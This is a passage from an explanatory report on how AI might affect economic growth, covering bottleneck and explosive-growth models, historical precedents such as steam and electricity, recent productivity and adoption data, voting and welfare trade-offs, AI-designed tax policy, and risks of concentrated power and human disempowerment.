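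| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2 |

Better design can partly make up for scarce sewing, for example through patterns with fewer seams. But even unlimited design only doubles output. Jones and Tonetti call tasks like sewing "weak links" and give a general formula for what happens when AI makes some tasks unlimited and nothing else changes:

gain factor = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

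Here s is the share of the economy that those tasks account for today. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. It is 0 if tasks have to come in fixed proportions, and 0.5 for the harmonic mean. The formula gives these increases in output:

| Tasks that become unlimited | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, about 2% of the economy | 0.7% | 2% | 6% |
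| Cognitive work, about a third of the economy | 14% | 50% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, which means that unlimited cognitive work would raise output by about 19 percent. This seems too low for the long run, because it assumes that the accountants and programmers AI replaces produce nothing else. If they moved into the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the gain would be about 48 percent. The result also depends heavily on σ, since the gain becomes unlimited as σ approaches 1, and economists can only estimate σ from much smaller changes than this.

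A bottleneck also lasts only until machines can do that task. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices at great speed, but people still have to choose which matrix to invert. An AI that could also make that choice would remove one bottleneck, but Jones argues that growth will speed up only when machines have taken over the vast majority of them.

### How growth could feed on itself

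Some economists think AI could cause explosive growth. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, defines this as growth at about ten times the usual rate in rich countries, or roughly 20 or 30 percent a year. Tom Davidson argued in a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that such growth was plausible this century.

One part of the argument concerns production. Today a factory that buys more sewing machines also needs more people to run them. If robots did all the work, new machines would bring their own labour, and the economy could grow as fast as it built them:

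growth = share of output invested × output per dollar of machines − share of machines that wear out

Jones and Tonetti assume that people invest 20 percent of output, each dollar of capital produces $0.40 a year, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. Growth would then be 3 percent a year, or 11 percent if better technology doubled what each dollar produced. Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even if people still did all the research, while automating only research might not.

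AI research could speed itself up too, because better AI systems can help design their successors. Suppose AI researchers take 12 months to double the efficiency of AI software, and that each doubling also doubles the amount of research they can do per month. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, the next three take about 9, 7 and 5 months. At this rate, efficiency would become infinite after four years, which is impossible, so something would have to slow the process down first. If each doubling instead took three times as much research as the last, the times would be 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress would slow down.

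The dividing line is whether each doubling needs less than twice as much research as the one before. Economists write this as

λ ÷ (1 − φ) > 1

Here λ (lambda) measures how much faster discoveries come when more researchers are at work. It is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of discovery. φ (phi) measures how past discoveries affect the search for new ones, and is negative if they make new ones harder to find. Jones and Tonetti use λ = 1 and φ = −2, values from earlier research on the whole economy. The left side is then only 1/3, which means each doubling takes eight times as much research as the last.

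But new ideas also raise output, and an economy with more output can pay for more research. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed that growth could explode if AI fully automated both production and research. For an economy where machines take over gradually, Jones and Tonetti's condition for an explosion is

Φ = E × λ ÷ (1 − φ) > 1

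E is the percentage by which output eventually rises when ideas increase by 1 percent, including output from the extra machines that people can then afford. Φ is the size of each round of extra ideas relative to the round before. If machines across the economy keep improving at their historical rate, Φ is 0.95. An extra 1 percent of ideas then raises output enough to fund a further 0.95 percent, then 0.90 percent, and so on, so growth rises but doesn't explode. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, Φ is 2.06 and each round is bigger than the last.

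Even then, the explosion takes decades in their simulations. At the historical rate, growth reaches only 2.5 percent in 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be with constant growth. At the computer industry's rate, growth starts at 4.2 percent and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

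Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model similar feedback loops and find much faster growth. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. Jones and Tonetti expect machines to take over those tasks slowly, as they did in the past. The history of machines such as combine harvesters may be a poor guide to how fast AI can learn new tasks, but the simulation assumes that one of the hardest steps, fully automating software research, has already happened.

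In *GATE* (2025), a model from the research group Epoch AI, the share of tasks that AI can do rises with the logarithm of the computing power used to train it, adjusted for better algorithms. For example, each tenfold increase might add 10 percent of all tasks until AI can do essentially all of them. Epoch chose this relationship for its simplicity, and nobody yet knows how much computing power full automation would need.

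Pascual Restrepo reaches a less dramatic conclusion even though he assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every task. In Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, long-run growth is

growth of output = growth of computing power × (1 + 1/β)

where β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 3 and computing power grows by 20 percent a year, output grows by about 27 percent. That is explosive by Erdil and Besiroglu's definition, but it doesn't keep accelerating. The main reason is that Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given. If a richer economy also built computers faster, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) allows, growth could accelerate again.

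### What could stop an explosion?

Erdil and Besiroglu complain that many objections to explosive growth aren't quantified. Rough estimates show that some of the proposed limits on growth are less strict than they sound.

**Physical capital.** Even robots would need time to build factories. If each dollar of capital still produced $0.40 a year, the economy could grow by at most 35 percent a year, even if people invested everything they produced. If they kept investing 20 percent, each dollar of capital would have to produce nearly four times as much as it does now for growth to reach 25 percent. Capital therefore doesn't rule out explosive growth, but such growth would require much more productive machines or far more saving.

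**Energy.** People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and several thousand times as much sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. If energy use grew by 25 percent a year, it would rise a hundredfold in about 21 years and still equal only a few percent of that sunlight. But if nuclear plants supplied that much energy, their waste heat alone would warm the planet about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. After 50 years of such growth, the economy would need more energy than the Earth receives from the Sun. So explosive growth could last for decades, but not much longer unless people produced much more with each unit of energy.

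**Slow experiments.** A new cotton plant needs a season to grow, and a drug trial can take years. If a tenth of the time it takes to develop a drug is waiting that nobody can shorten, greater intelligence can make the process at most ten times faster. Researchers could still test many more drugs at once. Software research has fewer such delays, but it needs computing power for experiments and data for training. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that a shortage of either could slow progress.

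**Demand.** When people eventually have enough T-shirts, they can spend their extra income on medicine, travel or larger homes. A stronger objection is that they will want things only other people can provide, such as live performances. If most spending went on these, growth in measured output would slow however productive the factories were. Restrepo replies that much of this work may not be essential, so the rest of the economy could keep growing without it.

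**Regulation.** Governments could refuse to permit new power stations, or require a doctor to approve every prescription. A rule that covers one essential task could create a bottleneck for many others. But a country that restricted automation could quickly fall behind. An economy growing at 25 percent a year would overtake one ten times its size, growing at 2 percent, in a little over 11 years. That would pressure governments to relax their rules, though they might also agree with each other to keep them.

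None of these obstacles clearly makes explosive growth impossible, but the economy would have to overcome all of them. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They warn against trusting this estimate too much, because it applies economic models to conditions in which nobody has tested them.

### What do economists and forecasters expect?

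Many people who build AI expect it to transform growth within years or decades, while leading economists publish models in which it barely changes growth for a generation. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes this disagreement mostly to economists' belief in bottlenecks.

A survey published in March 2026 partly supports Coey. Karger and colleagues questioned economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, forecasters with excellent records, and members of the public. The median person in every group expected the American economy to grow by about 2.5 percent a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically predicted 2.0 percent in the medium run and 1.7 percent in the long run. The economists surveyed made their forecast even though they gave, on average, a 61 percent chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030.

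Karger and colleagues also asked economists what would happen if AI progressed rapidly. In this scenario, by 2030 AI does years of research in months or days, outperforms all freelance software engineers, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. The economists predicted growth of only 3.5 percent a year by 2050. At that rate, output doubles in 20 years, compared with 35 years at 2 percent. They also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62 to 55 percent.

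Most of the disagreement in the survey was about what very capable AI would do to the economy, not about how soon it would arrive. Faster progress in AI might therefore do little to reduce the disagreement between economists and AI optimists. The scenario described what AI could do, not how widely people used it, and the economists gave slow adoption as one reason for caution. But a forecast of 3.5 percent growth is hard to defend if robots can do most physical work as cheaply as people, because that would remove many of the bottlenecks.

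### What would still be scarce?

Full automation would make some coordination problems easier. A planner wouldn't need to match people with jobs or learn what only an experienced machinist knows. There would be no human managers to divert resources to themselves, though the AI systems that replaced them would need to be trustworthy.

Even with fully capable AI, somebody would still have to decide how to use limited resources. A chip controlling a sewing robot can't search for new drugs at the same time. Restrepo describes the economic problem in such a world as how to allocate finite computing power and human skill. Human work would still be useful, because a human gardener frees computing power for something else.

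Restrepo calculates how much computing power an economy should devote to research rather than production. In the long run, the best share is

g ÷ (βρ + (1 + β)γg)

g is the growth rate of computing power, and β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. ρ (rho) measures how much people discount future benefits just because they come later, and γ (gamma) measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If g is 20 percent, β is 3 and ρ is 2 percent, the best share for research is 23 percent when γ is 1 and 12 percent when γ is 2. The choice of γ is partly a judgement about how much people today should give up for richer descendants, so better computing cannot settle it.

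AI could also expand the supply of energy and usable land, as Restrepo expects. But the supply of some things is fixed. Only so many homes can overlook a particular beach, and people with higher incomes would bid more for them. Whoever ran the economy would need prices or some other rule to decide who got one.

Rapid growth would also make an economy harder to plan. When output grows by 2 percent a year, last year's output equals 98 percent of this year's, but at 30 percent growth it equals only 77 percent. Many of the additional goods might be new products, and a planner would have no sales records for estimating demand for them.

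## What do earlier technologies and current data show about the pace of change?

Economists who expect AI to change growth slowly often point to steam, electricity and computers, which each took decades to make a whole economy noticeably more productive. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, called such inventions general-purpose technologies and defined them by three features: many industries use them, they keep improving, and they make research in those industries more productive. Electric motors, for example, spread from factories to trams and kitchens, became smaller and cheaper, and led engineers to invent machines that steam could not have driven. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), Federal Reserve economists judge that AI appears to have all three features.

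### Steam, electricity and computers

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but steam supplied no more power than water in Britain until 1830. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated how much steam, including railways, added to British productivity growth, and compared it with computers and telecommunications in the United States:

| Technology | Period | Percentage points added to yearly labour productivity growth |
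|---|---|---|
| Steam (Britain) | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| | 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Computers (United States) | 1974–1990 | 0.68 |
| | 1991–1995 | 0.87 |
| | 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

Steam power added very little to economic growth during the Industrial Revolution. Early engines burned so much coal that water power stayed cheaper for many jobs. A horsepower of steam cost a Manchester textile mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. The cost fell to £8 by 1870 and £4 by 1910, after engineers learned to build safe high-pressure boilers. Even in 1870, mines and cotton mills used almost half of Britain's steam power.

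Electricity was quicker, but factories were still slow to adopt it. Light bulbs were available by 1879, and generating stations were running in London and New York by 1881, but in 1900 electric motors provided less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. In *Computer and Dynamo*, the economic historian Paul David explained why this delay mattered for computers. A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned shafts and belts on every floor, so owners stacked the machines close to it. The first owners to buy electric motors often replaced the engine but kept the shafts, which saved little.

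The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then build light, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, places the whole change between 1880 and 1930, and thinks the extra output from the same workers and buildings mattered more than the energy saved. David calculated that the spread of electric motors could statistically account for about half of the acceleration in American manufacturing productivity in the 1920s, some 40 years after the first power stations.

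In 1987 the American economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were showing up everywhere except in the productivity figures. Fortune (2026) reports that commentators now apply the remark to AI. Crafts thinks there was less of a paradox than Solow supposed, and suggests the real puzzle may be why people expected so much from computers. In the years around Solow's remark, computers were already adding more to growth each year than steam ever had. A little under 0.2 percentage points of that contribution comes from the way American statisticians adjust for improvements in computers, but the rest is still larger than steam's contribution in its best period.

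American labour productivity growth rose from about 1.5 percent a year in the early 1990s to 2.4 percent in 1996–2001. Making and using computers accounted for about three-quarters of that 2.4 percent. The boom was over by about 2005, so even a successful general-purpose technology may raise growth for only a decade.

### Why productivity can fall first

The economists Chad Syverson, Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock call the usual pattern a productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce goods worth $10 million a year. The firm assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI, so output falls to $9 million. Statisticians record a 10 percent drop in productivity because they count the ten employees' hours but not the redesign those hours produce. If the ten had built a warehouse instead, statisticians would have counted it as output.

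The error later reverses. Suppose all 100 employees return to their usual work after the redesign and produce $11 million. Measured productivity rises 22 percent from its low point. Some of this gain is the return on last year's investment, but because nobody recorded the redesign as capital, the firm seems to be getting more from the same inputs.

Syverson and his co-authors found that such errors can last well over a decade. When they counted the hidden investment that went with computers and software, total factor productivity came out 15.9 percent higher than in the official figures, according to Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*

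The J-curve is a good reason not to dismiss AI just because productivity is growing slowly. But it also makes optimism about AI hard to refute, since slow growth fits both a technology that firms are still installing and one that doesn't do much. The J-curve also suggests a smoother path than the one David described, in which a factory that kept its old shafts gained almost nothing from electricity, however long it waited, until someone rebuilt it.

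### Did these technologies favour planners or markets?

Railways needed managers before almost any other private business did. In 1841 two trains collided head-on on the Western Railroad in Massachusetts. The company responded by splitting the line into divisions and giving named managers fixed responsibilities and reports to file. The historian Alfred Chandler treats this as one of the first modern management structures in American business in *The Visible Hand* (1977). By 1891 the Pennsylvania Railroad had more than 110,000 employees, nearly three times as many as the US armed forces. The telegraph made railways of this size possible by letting a central office follow trains across hundreds of miles.

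The telegraph also helped people who traded without any central office. Before 1866, news of cotton prices took about ten days to cross the Atlantic by ship. Claudia Steinwender's *Real Effects of Information Frictions* (2018) found that the average gap between Liverpool and New York prices fell by about a third after the first lasting transatlantic cable opened. Exporters could see what British mills needed and adjust their shipments.

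Computers also had mixed effects on who makes decisions. Nicholas Bloom, Luis Garicano, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen compared about 1,000 American and European manufacturers in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (2014). Plant managers made more of the hiring and investment decisions where software gave them better data, since people who can look up an answer don't need to ask their boss. Where internal networks made it simple to contact headquarters, plant managers and workers decided less, since people pass more problems upwards when asking is easy.

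A shop manager can ask AI what to stock, and headquarters can have it read every shop's reports. Because AI can do both, Bloom and colleagues' results don't show whether it will centralise or decentralise decisions. But they are evidence against assuming that better technology always centralises decisions the way it did at Walmart.

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg identified a weakness in markets that a planner might correct. Motor manufacturers have little reason to develop small motors until factories have a use for them, and factory owners won't redesign their buildings until those motors exist. Each side gains from improvements that the other pays for, so both may invest "too little, too late". One large, predictable customer can get both sides to invest, as the American military and space programme did by buying early computer chips, and a government can be that customer without planning the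 rest of the economy.

### Is AI already raising productivity?

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026). A single quarter means little, and a month earlier statisticians had estimated that quarter's growth at 3.6 percent. Over the whole year, productivity rose 2.4 percent. Since the end of 2019 it has grown 2.3 percent a year, which is faster than the 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019 but close to the 2.2 percent average since 1947.

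Europe's figures are weaker. Eurostat's *GDP up by 0.4% and employment stable in the euro area* (2026) shows that euro area output rose 1.3 percent over the same year and hours worked rose 0.5 percent. Output per hour therefore rose by about 0.8 percent. The Brussels Times' *EU productivity growth accelerates as Estonia leads with sharpest gains in years* (2026) puts the figure for the whole European Union at 1.1 percent. European firms can buy most of the same AI models, so access to them is unlikely to explain the gap with the United States.

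Timing is the main problem with crediting AI for the American productivity pickup. Syverson dates it from mid-2022, when AI investment was still small and ChatGPT was some months from release. Carollo and colleagues also think the causes mostly predate generative AI. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* offers another explanation, that many firms kept more staff than they needed during the pandemic and later produced more without hiring. In its comparison of industries, keeping extra staff helped explain which ones sped up, but none of six measures of AI use did.

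Recent growth also seems to come more from added equipment than from new technology. Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, attributes 1.3 percentage points of the 2.5 percent annual growth since the start of 2023 to extra capital and more intensive use of existing resources. Total factor productivity contributed only 0.7 points, compared with 0.5 between 2005 and 2022 and 2.0 in the boom of 1996–2004. Some of the extra capital is AI equipment, but building a data centre raises output even if no one uses it well afterwards.

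If AI had caused the pickup, the industries that use it most should have sped up most. Syverson finds such a link across industries, but it is weak enough to be due to chance. The main exception is retail, which sped up a lot while using little AI. Without retail, the link is more than twice as strong, though Syverson admits that dropping an industry because it doesn't fit is risky. Cakir Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, also find faster growth in industries with more AI, but conclude that AI adoption explains little of the national change.

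Optimists can reply that the data looked similar early in the last boom. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate the chance that the economy has entered a period of high growth. The estimate is 57 percent based on labour productivity and 21 percent based on total factor productivity. When the researchers used only data up to 1997, after the boom had begun, the model's results were also uncertain, and the estimate based on labour productivity was again higher. The present data are therefore compatible with a boom, but the evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also checked how often similar signals appeared without a boom following.

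In an interview reported in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), Jason Furman guessed that AI had contributed about half a percentage point of the roughly 14 percent growth in American productivity since 2019. He thinks perhaps a tenth of firms have worked out how to gain a lot from AI, while most have barely started and some are losing time on experiments. Imas is more optimistic, and by March 2026 thought that AI was beginning to show up in the national figures. But the case for a large effect so far is weak, because productivity growth picked up too early and total factor productivity has risen too little.

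### Many users, little use

Survey estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. About 18 percent of American firms used it at the end of 2025, according to US Census Bureau survey data in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (2026). The American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports that in a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia around the same time, 69 percent said their businesses used AI. The two surveys differ in their questions and in the firms they cover. The Census sample includes many very small businesses, which use AI less.

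Even firms that use AI may not use it much. TBPN Digest's *Fed research reveals 80% of firms report no AI productivity impact* (2026) reports that executives averaged only 1.5 hours a week using AI and expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over three years. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, describe adoption among American firms as "widespread but shallow". The executives they surveyed also believed AI had raised productivity more than their firms' revenues implied.

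Controlled studies of individual workers have mostly found gains. Imas reviews many of them, including these:

| Workers | AI system | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 5,172 customer-support agents | Assistant built on GPT-3, 2020–21 | About 15% more problems solved per hour, with little gain for the most skilled |
| Nearly 5,000 software developers | GitHub Copilot, 2022–23 | 26% more code changes completed |
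| 758 management consultants | GPT-4, 2023 | 25% faster on tasks that suited AI, but 19 points worse on one that didn't |
| 640 Kenyan business owners | GPT-4, 2023 | No clear average effect on revenue or profit |
| 16 experienced open-source developers | Mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, early 2025 | 19% slower |
| 1,174 Argentine adults | GPT-4.1, published in 2026 | Higher scores, and a 75% smaller gap between more and less educated people |

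All the models in these studies are far behind the best of December 2026, and most of the studies predate AI agents that can finish long tasks alone, so the results probably understate what AI can do for a worker now. The sixteen developers, however, mistakenly believed AI had made them 20 percent faster. If skilled people can misjudge their own speed by that much, surveys that ask executives about productivity are poor evidence for or against gains from AI.

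Faster tasks don't always make firms more productive. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) point out in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that a firm gains little from writing code 10 percent faster if the code then waits for someone to review it. In a study also covered in Imas's review, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard followed 25,000 Danish workers in jobs exposed to AI. Many said chatbots saved them time, yet two years after the release of ChatGPT their recorded hours and pay had not changed. The data were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2 percent.

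### Young workers first?

If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, the effect might appear in employment data before productivity data. Three studies from 2026 reached different results. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, published in August, Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen estimated that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no clear fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, because young people were also finding fewer jobs in occupations with little exposure.

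The Canadian result shows why the other two are hard to interpret. Young people are usually the first to suffer when firms stop hiring, for instance after interest rates rise, and the firms that use AI most include technology companies that hired heavily during the pandemic. Comparing exposed and unexposed jobs only partly removes this problem. All three studies find no general collapse in employment. Firms seem to be adjusting mainly by hiring fewer beginners, which costs them little now but could leave them short of experienced staff later.

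### Could AI spread faster than electricity did?

Firms can start using AI without waiting for a new network of wires. Most already have computers, digital records and cloud services, as the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) notes. A small business can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, whereas a factory owner in 1900 might have had to put up a new building to use electric power.

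AI is also getting cheaper much faster than steam did. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year. At that rate, the cost of a given task would fall by 80 percent in about 18 months. After 1830, the cost of steam power in a textile mill took 80 years to fall that far. Firms may not see the whole saving, because demand from data centres has pushed up the price of memory chips.

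The most important difference between AI and earlier technologies is that AI can help firms adopt it. Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't redesign a factory, an AI agent can write the software that connects it to a firm's records, draft new procedures and train the staff. If earlier technologies spread slowly because firms had to reorganise, AI could shorten the delay a great deal by doing part of that work. Better models may help with this even if firms are slow to make full use of the current ones.

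Some causes of delay are harder for AI to remove. A hospital can connect an AI to its records in a week and then spend a year deciding who is responsible if the AI makes a mistake. Managers may resist a redesign that abolishes their jobs, much as Soviet ministries resisted Glushkov's network. Displaced workers need time to find other work, and the National Academies' report warns that productivity gains will be smaller if those workers end up in less productive jobs. Robots, power stations and data centres also take years to build.

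New firms avoid many of these problems because they have no old procedures to replace. But they need time to grow, and in industries such as electricity or healthcare they also need permits. AI will therefore probably spread fastest through software and office work, and much more slowly where firms need new buildings or official approval.

### How far can three precedents take us?

The lag between a new technology's arrival and its main effect on productivity has become shorter. Crafts puts it at about 80 years for steam and 40 for electricity. For computers it was roughly 25 years, from the first microprocessor in 1971 to the productivity acceleration of the mid-1990s. If the lag halved again, counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022, AI's main effect would arrive in the mid-2030s.

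That forecast depends heavily on the start date chosen for each technology. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, and counting from then would make steam's lag nearly 140 years instead of 80. If AI's start were dated to the neural networks of 2012, the boom would be expected to start about now. With only three cases, it is easy to choose dates that produce a neat pattern.

Economists also picked these cases because they succeeded. Their lists leave out airships, which once seemed likely to change transport. The precedents show that a technology can matter enormously after decades of disappointing statistics, but they don't show how often a disappointing technology turns out to matter.

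Earlier technologies are also a poor guide to the fastest pace of change AI could bring. Syverson notes that past booms raised productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year for a decade or two, far less than explosive growth would require. But people still did most of the thinking after steam engines and computers arrived, including the work of inventing better ones. The historical record is good evidence about AI as a tool that firms have to learn to use, but much weaker evidence about AI that could do nearly all cognitive work itself.

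Soto and colleagues suggest watching for a widening productivity gap between industries that are more and less exposed to AI. So far, productivity in the groups they compare has followed fairly steady trends. If finance, software and professional services pulled clearly ahead, that would be a more useful sign than timelines based on steam power or electricity.

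## Who would set the goals and hold the power?

Even a planner that knew every fact and could solve every equation would need someone to set its goal. In the workshop example, the best plan was 30 shirts and 40 boxes of bandages, but it would have been 70 boxes and no shirts if a box had been worth 6 points instead of 3. In a market, everyone who spends money has a say in this choice, and people with more money have more say. A planner for the whole economy needs a single goal, so people who disagree have to settle on one.

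### Three voters and a plot of land

Voting is the obvious way to choose a goal. Suppose three people have to decide what to build on a plot of land:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | Hospital | Homes | Data centre |
| Bruno | Homes | Data centre | Hospital |
| Celia | Data centre | Hospital | Homes |

Asha and Celia prefer the hospital to homes. Asha and Bruno prefer homes to the data centre. But Bruno and Celia prefer the data centre to the hospital. Every option therefore loses to another by two votes to one. If officials hold a vote between two options and then put the winner against the third, the official who picks the first pair decides the result.

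In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that other voting rules can't fully escape such problems. He considered rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking for society, whatever those people prefer. He set three conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does society.
- Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

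Arrow's theorem is that no rule can meet all three conditions. Majority voting fails because it can produce a cycle, as it does here. Giving points for each place in a ranking avoids the cycle but breaks the second condition, because adding an option that can't win may change which of the others wins.

A superintelligence couldn't get around the theorem, but real disagreements are often easier to resolve. If people are choosing a tax rate and each prefers rates closer to their own favourite, majority voting gives a consistent answer. Choosing what a whole economy should produce is unlikely to be that simple.

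### Weighing one person's gain against another's

Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only rankings. They ignore how strongly people feel, even if the hospital would save Celia's life. A social welfare function can take this into account by turning everyone's wellbeing into one score. Suppose a planner can choose among three plans for Maria and Tom, and somehow knows how well off each would be:

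| Plan | Maria | Tom | Score if both count equally | Score if Tom counts double | Score if Tom counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 10 | **100** | 110 | 120 |
| Y | 65 | 30 | 95 | **125** | 155 |
| Z | 40 | 40 | 80 | 120 | **160** |

All three plans are Pareto efficient, since switching from one to another always makes somebody worse off. The best plan is X if Maria and Tom count equally, Y if Tom counts double and Z if he counts triple. A planner who cared only about the worse-off person would also choose Z.

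Better data could improve the estimates of Maria's and Tom's wellbeing, but it couldn't show how much weight to give Tom's. Some philosophers think such questions have correct answers, which a superintelligence might find, but people would still have to decide whether to accept those answers.

### An AI that designs taxes

Researchers have tested how an AI's choice of policy depends on its goal. In *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), simulated workers gathered wood and stone, traded, and built houses for coins. More skilled workers earned more per house. An AI acting as the government set a tax rate for each of seven income bands and shared the revenue equally among the workers. It had data on their earnings but not their skill.

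Both sides used reinforcement learning, which means they learned by trial and error to raise a score. Workers gained from having coins and lost from effort. The government's score was

score = equality × productivity

Equality runs from 0, if one worker has all the coins, to 1, if everyone has the same number. Productivity is the total number of coins. Compared with no taxes, the AI's rates raised equality by 47 percent and cut productivity by 11 percent, so its score rose by about 31 percent. A government that cared only about productivity would have considered the same tax rates a failure.

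A later version of *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) tested the AI on its original goal, equality times productivity, and on a second one, the sum of workers' wellbeing with extra weight for those on low incomes. With four workers, the AI beat Emmanuel Saez's well-known tax formula by 12 percent on the first goal and 8 percent on the second. With ten workers, its lead shrank to 8.6 and 2 percent, and the two goals led to clearly different taxes, with lower rates overall under the first.

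The goal also affected which of the older tax systems did better. Saez's formula always beat a version of the US federal income tax on the second goal, but often lost to it on the first. So saying that the AI found a better tax means little unless we know which goal the tax was judged by.

One of the AI's tax schedules charged the highest rates on middle incomes and the lowest on the bands just above and below. Zheng and colleagues said they couldn't give an intuitive explanation for such schedules. Without one, voters would find them hard to challenge. The researchers also said the work wasn't ready for real policy. The simulated workers learned to shift income between years to pay less tax, but the journal version of *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) notes that the workers couldn't hide income, as real taxpayers sometimes do.

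Later researchers used language models instead. *TaxAgent* (2025) also reports beating Saez's formula in a simulation. *LLM Economist* (2025) simulated 100 workers and experimented with letting them vote.

Another approach is to train an AI to find policies that real people vote for. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in which AI found ways of sharing money that won a majority among human players. Voting gives people a say in the result, but a majority can treat a minority badly. If three people are sharing $90, two of them can outvote an equal split and take $45 each, leaving the third with nothing. The third can then offer one of them $60 and keep $30, and that proposal also wins by two votes to one.

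### Power without people

Whoever chooses the goal would have great power, and AI could concentrate power even if nobody planned the economy. Myerson (2026), in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, divides workers into "networkers", who handle information and could work from home during the pandemic, and "caretakers", who had to be physically present. He argues that motors replaced human muscles, while electric communications made human brains more useful. Large organisations then needed many educated staff, who formed a growing middle class that may have helped democracy spread.

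Myerson fears that AI will do the reverse. If it replaces networkers, fewer people could run larger organisations. He warns that this could concentrate global power and undermine political institutions unless societies strengthen their local foundations. He also suggests taxing AI to pay for human education, since employers may pay less for human intelligence. His account of why democracy spread is plausible but hard to test, and the evidence on whether AI makes firms larger is mixed.

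Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, whose café model suggests that AI gives central ownership an advantage, describe other ways that economic power can become political power. Large firms can afford more lobbying, and firms whose AI systems search and summarise the news can influence what voters know. If people invest less in education, they may also take less part in politics. But Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think the danger depends more on whether powerful organisations are accountable than on centralisation itself.

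*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work. Workers can strike, taxpayers can resist and soldiers can refuse orders. If machines do all the work, people lose that leverage, even if every AI follows its instructions and none tries to seize power.

People could lose influence while getting richer. Consumer spending is about 70 percent of the American economy. Suppose consumer spending grows by 3 percent a year while all other spending, increasingly by AI-run firms, grows by 25 percent. After 20 years, consumers would spend 80 percent more than today, but their spending would make up less than 5 percent of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In their worst case, AI-run firms outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities.

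Taxing AI firms and giving people the money would help, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that it would leave people dependent on a government that no longer needed them. They compare this with countries that live off oil revenue and need little tax from their citizens. *Position* (2026) makes the same comparison but exaggerates in claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Norway also earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. Norway's example supports *Position*'s main recommendation, to tax AI use before governments lose the incentive to look after their citizens.

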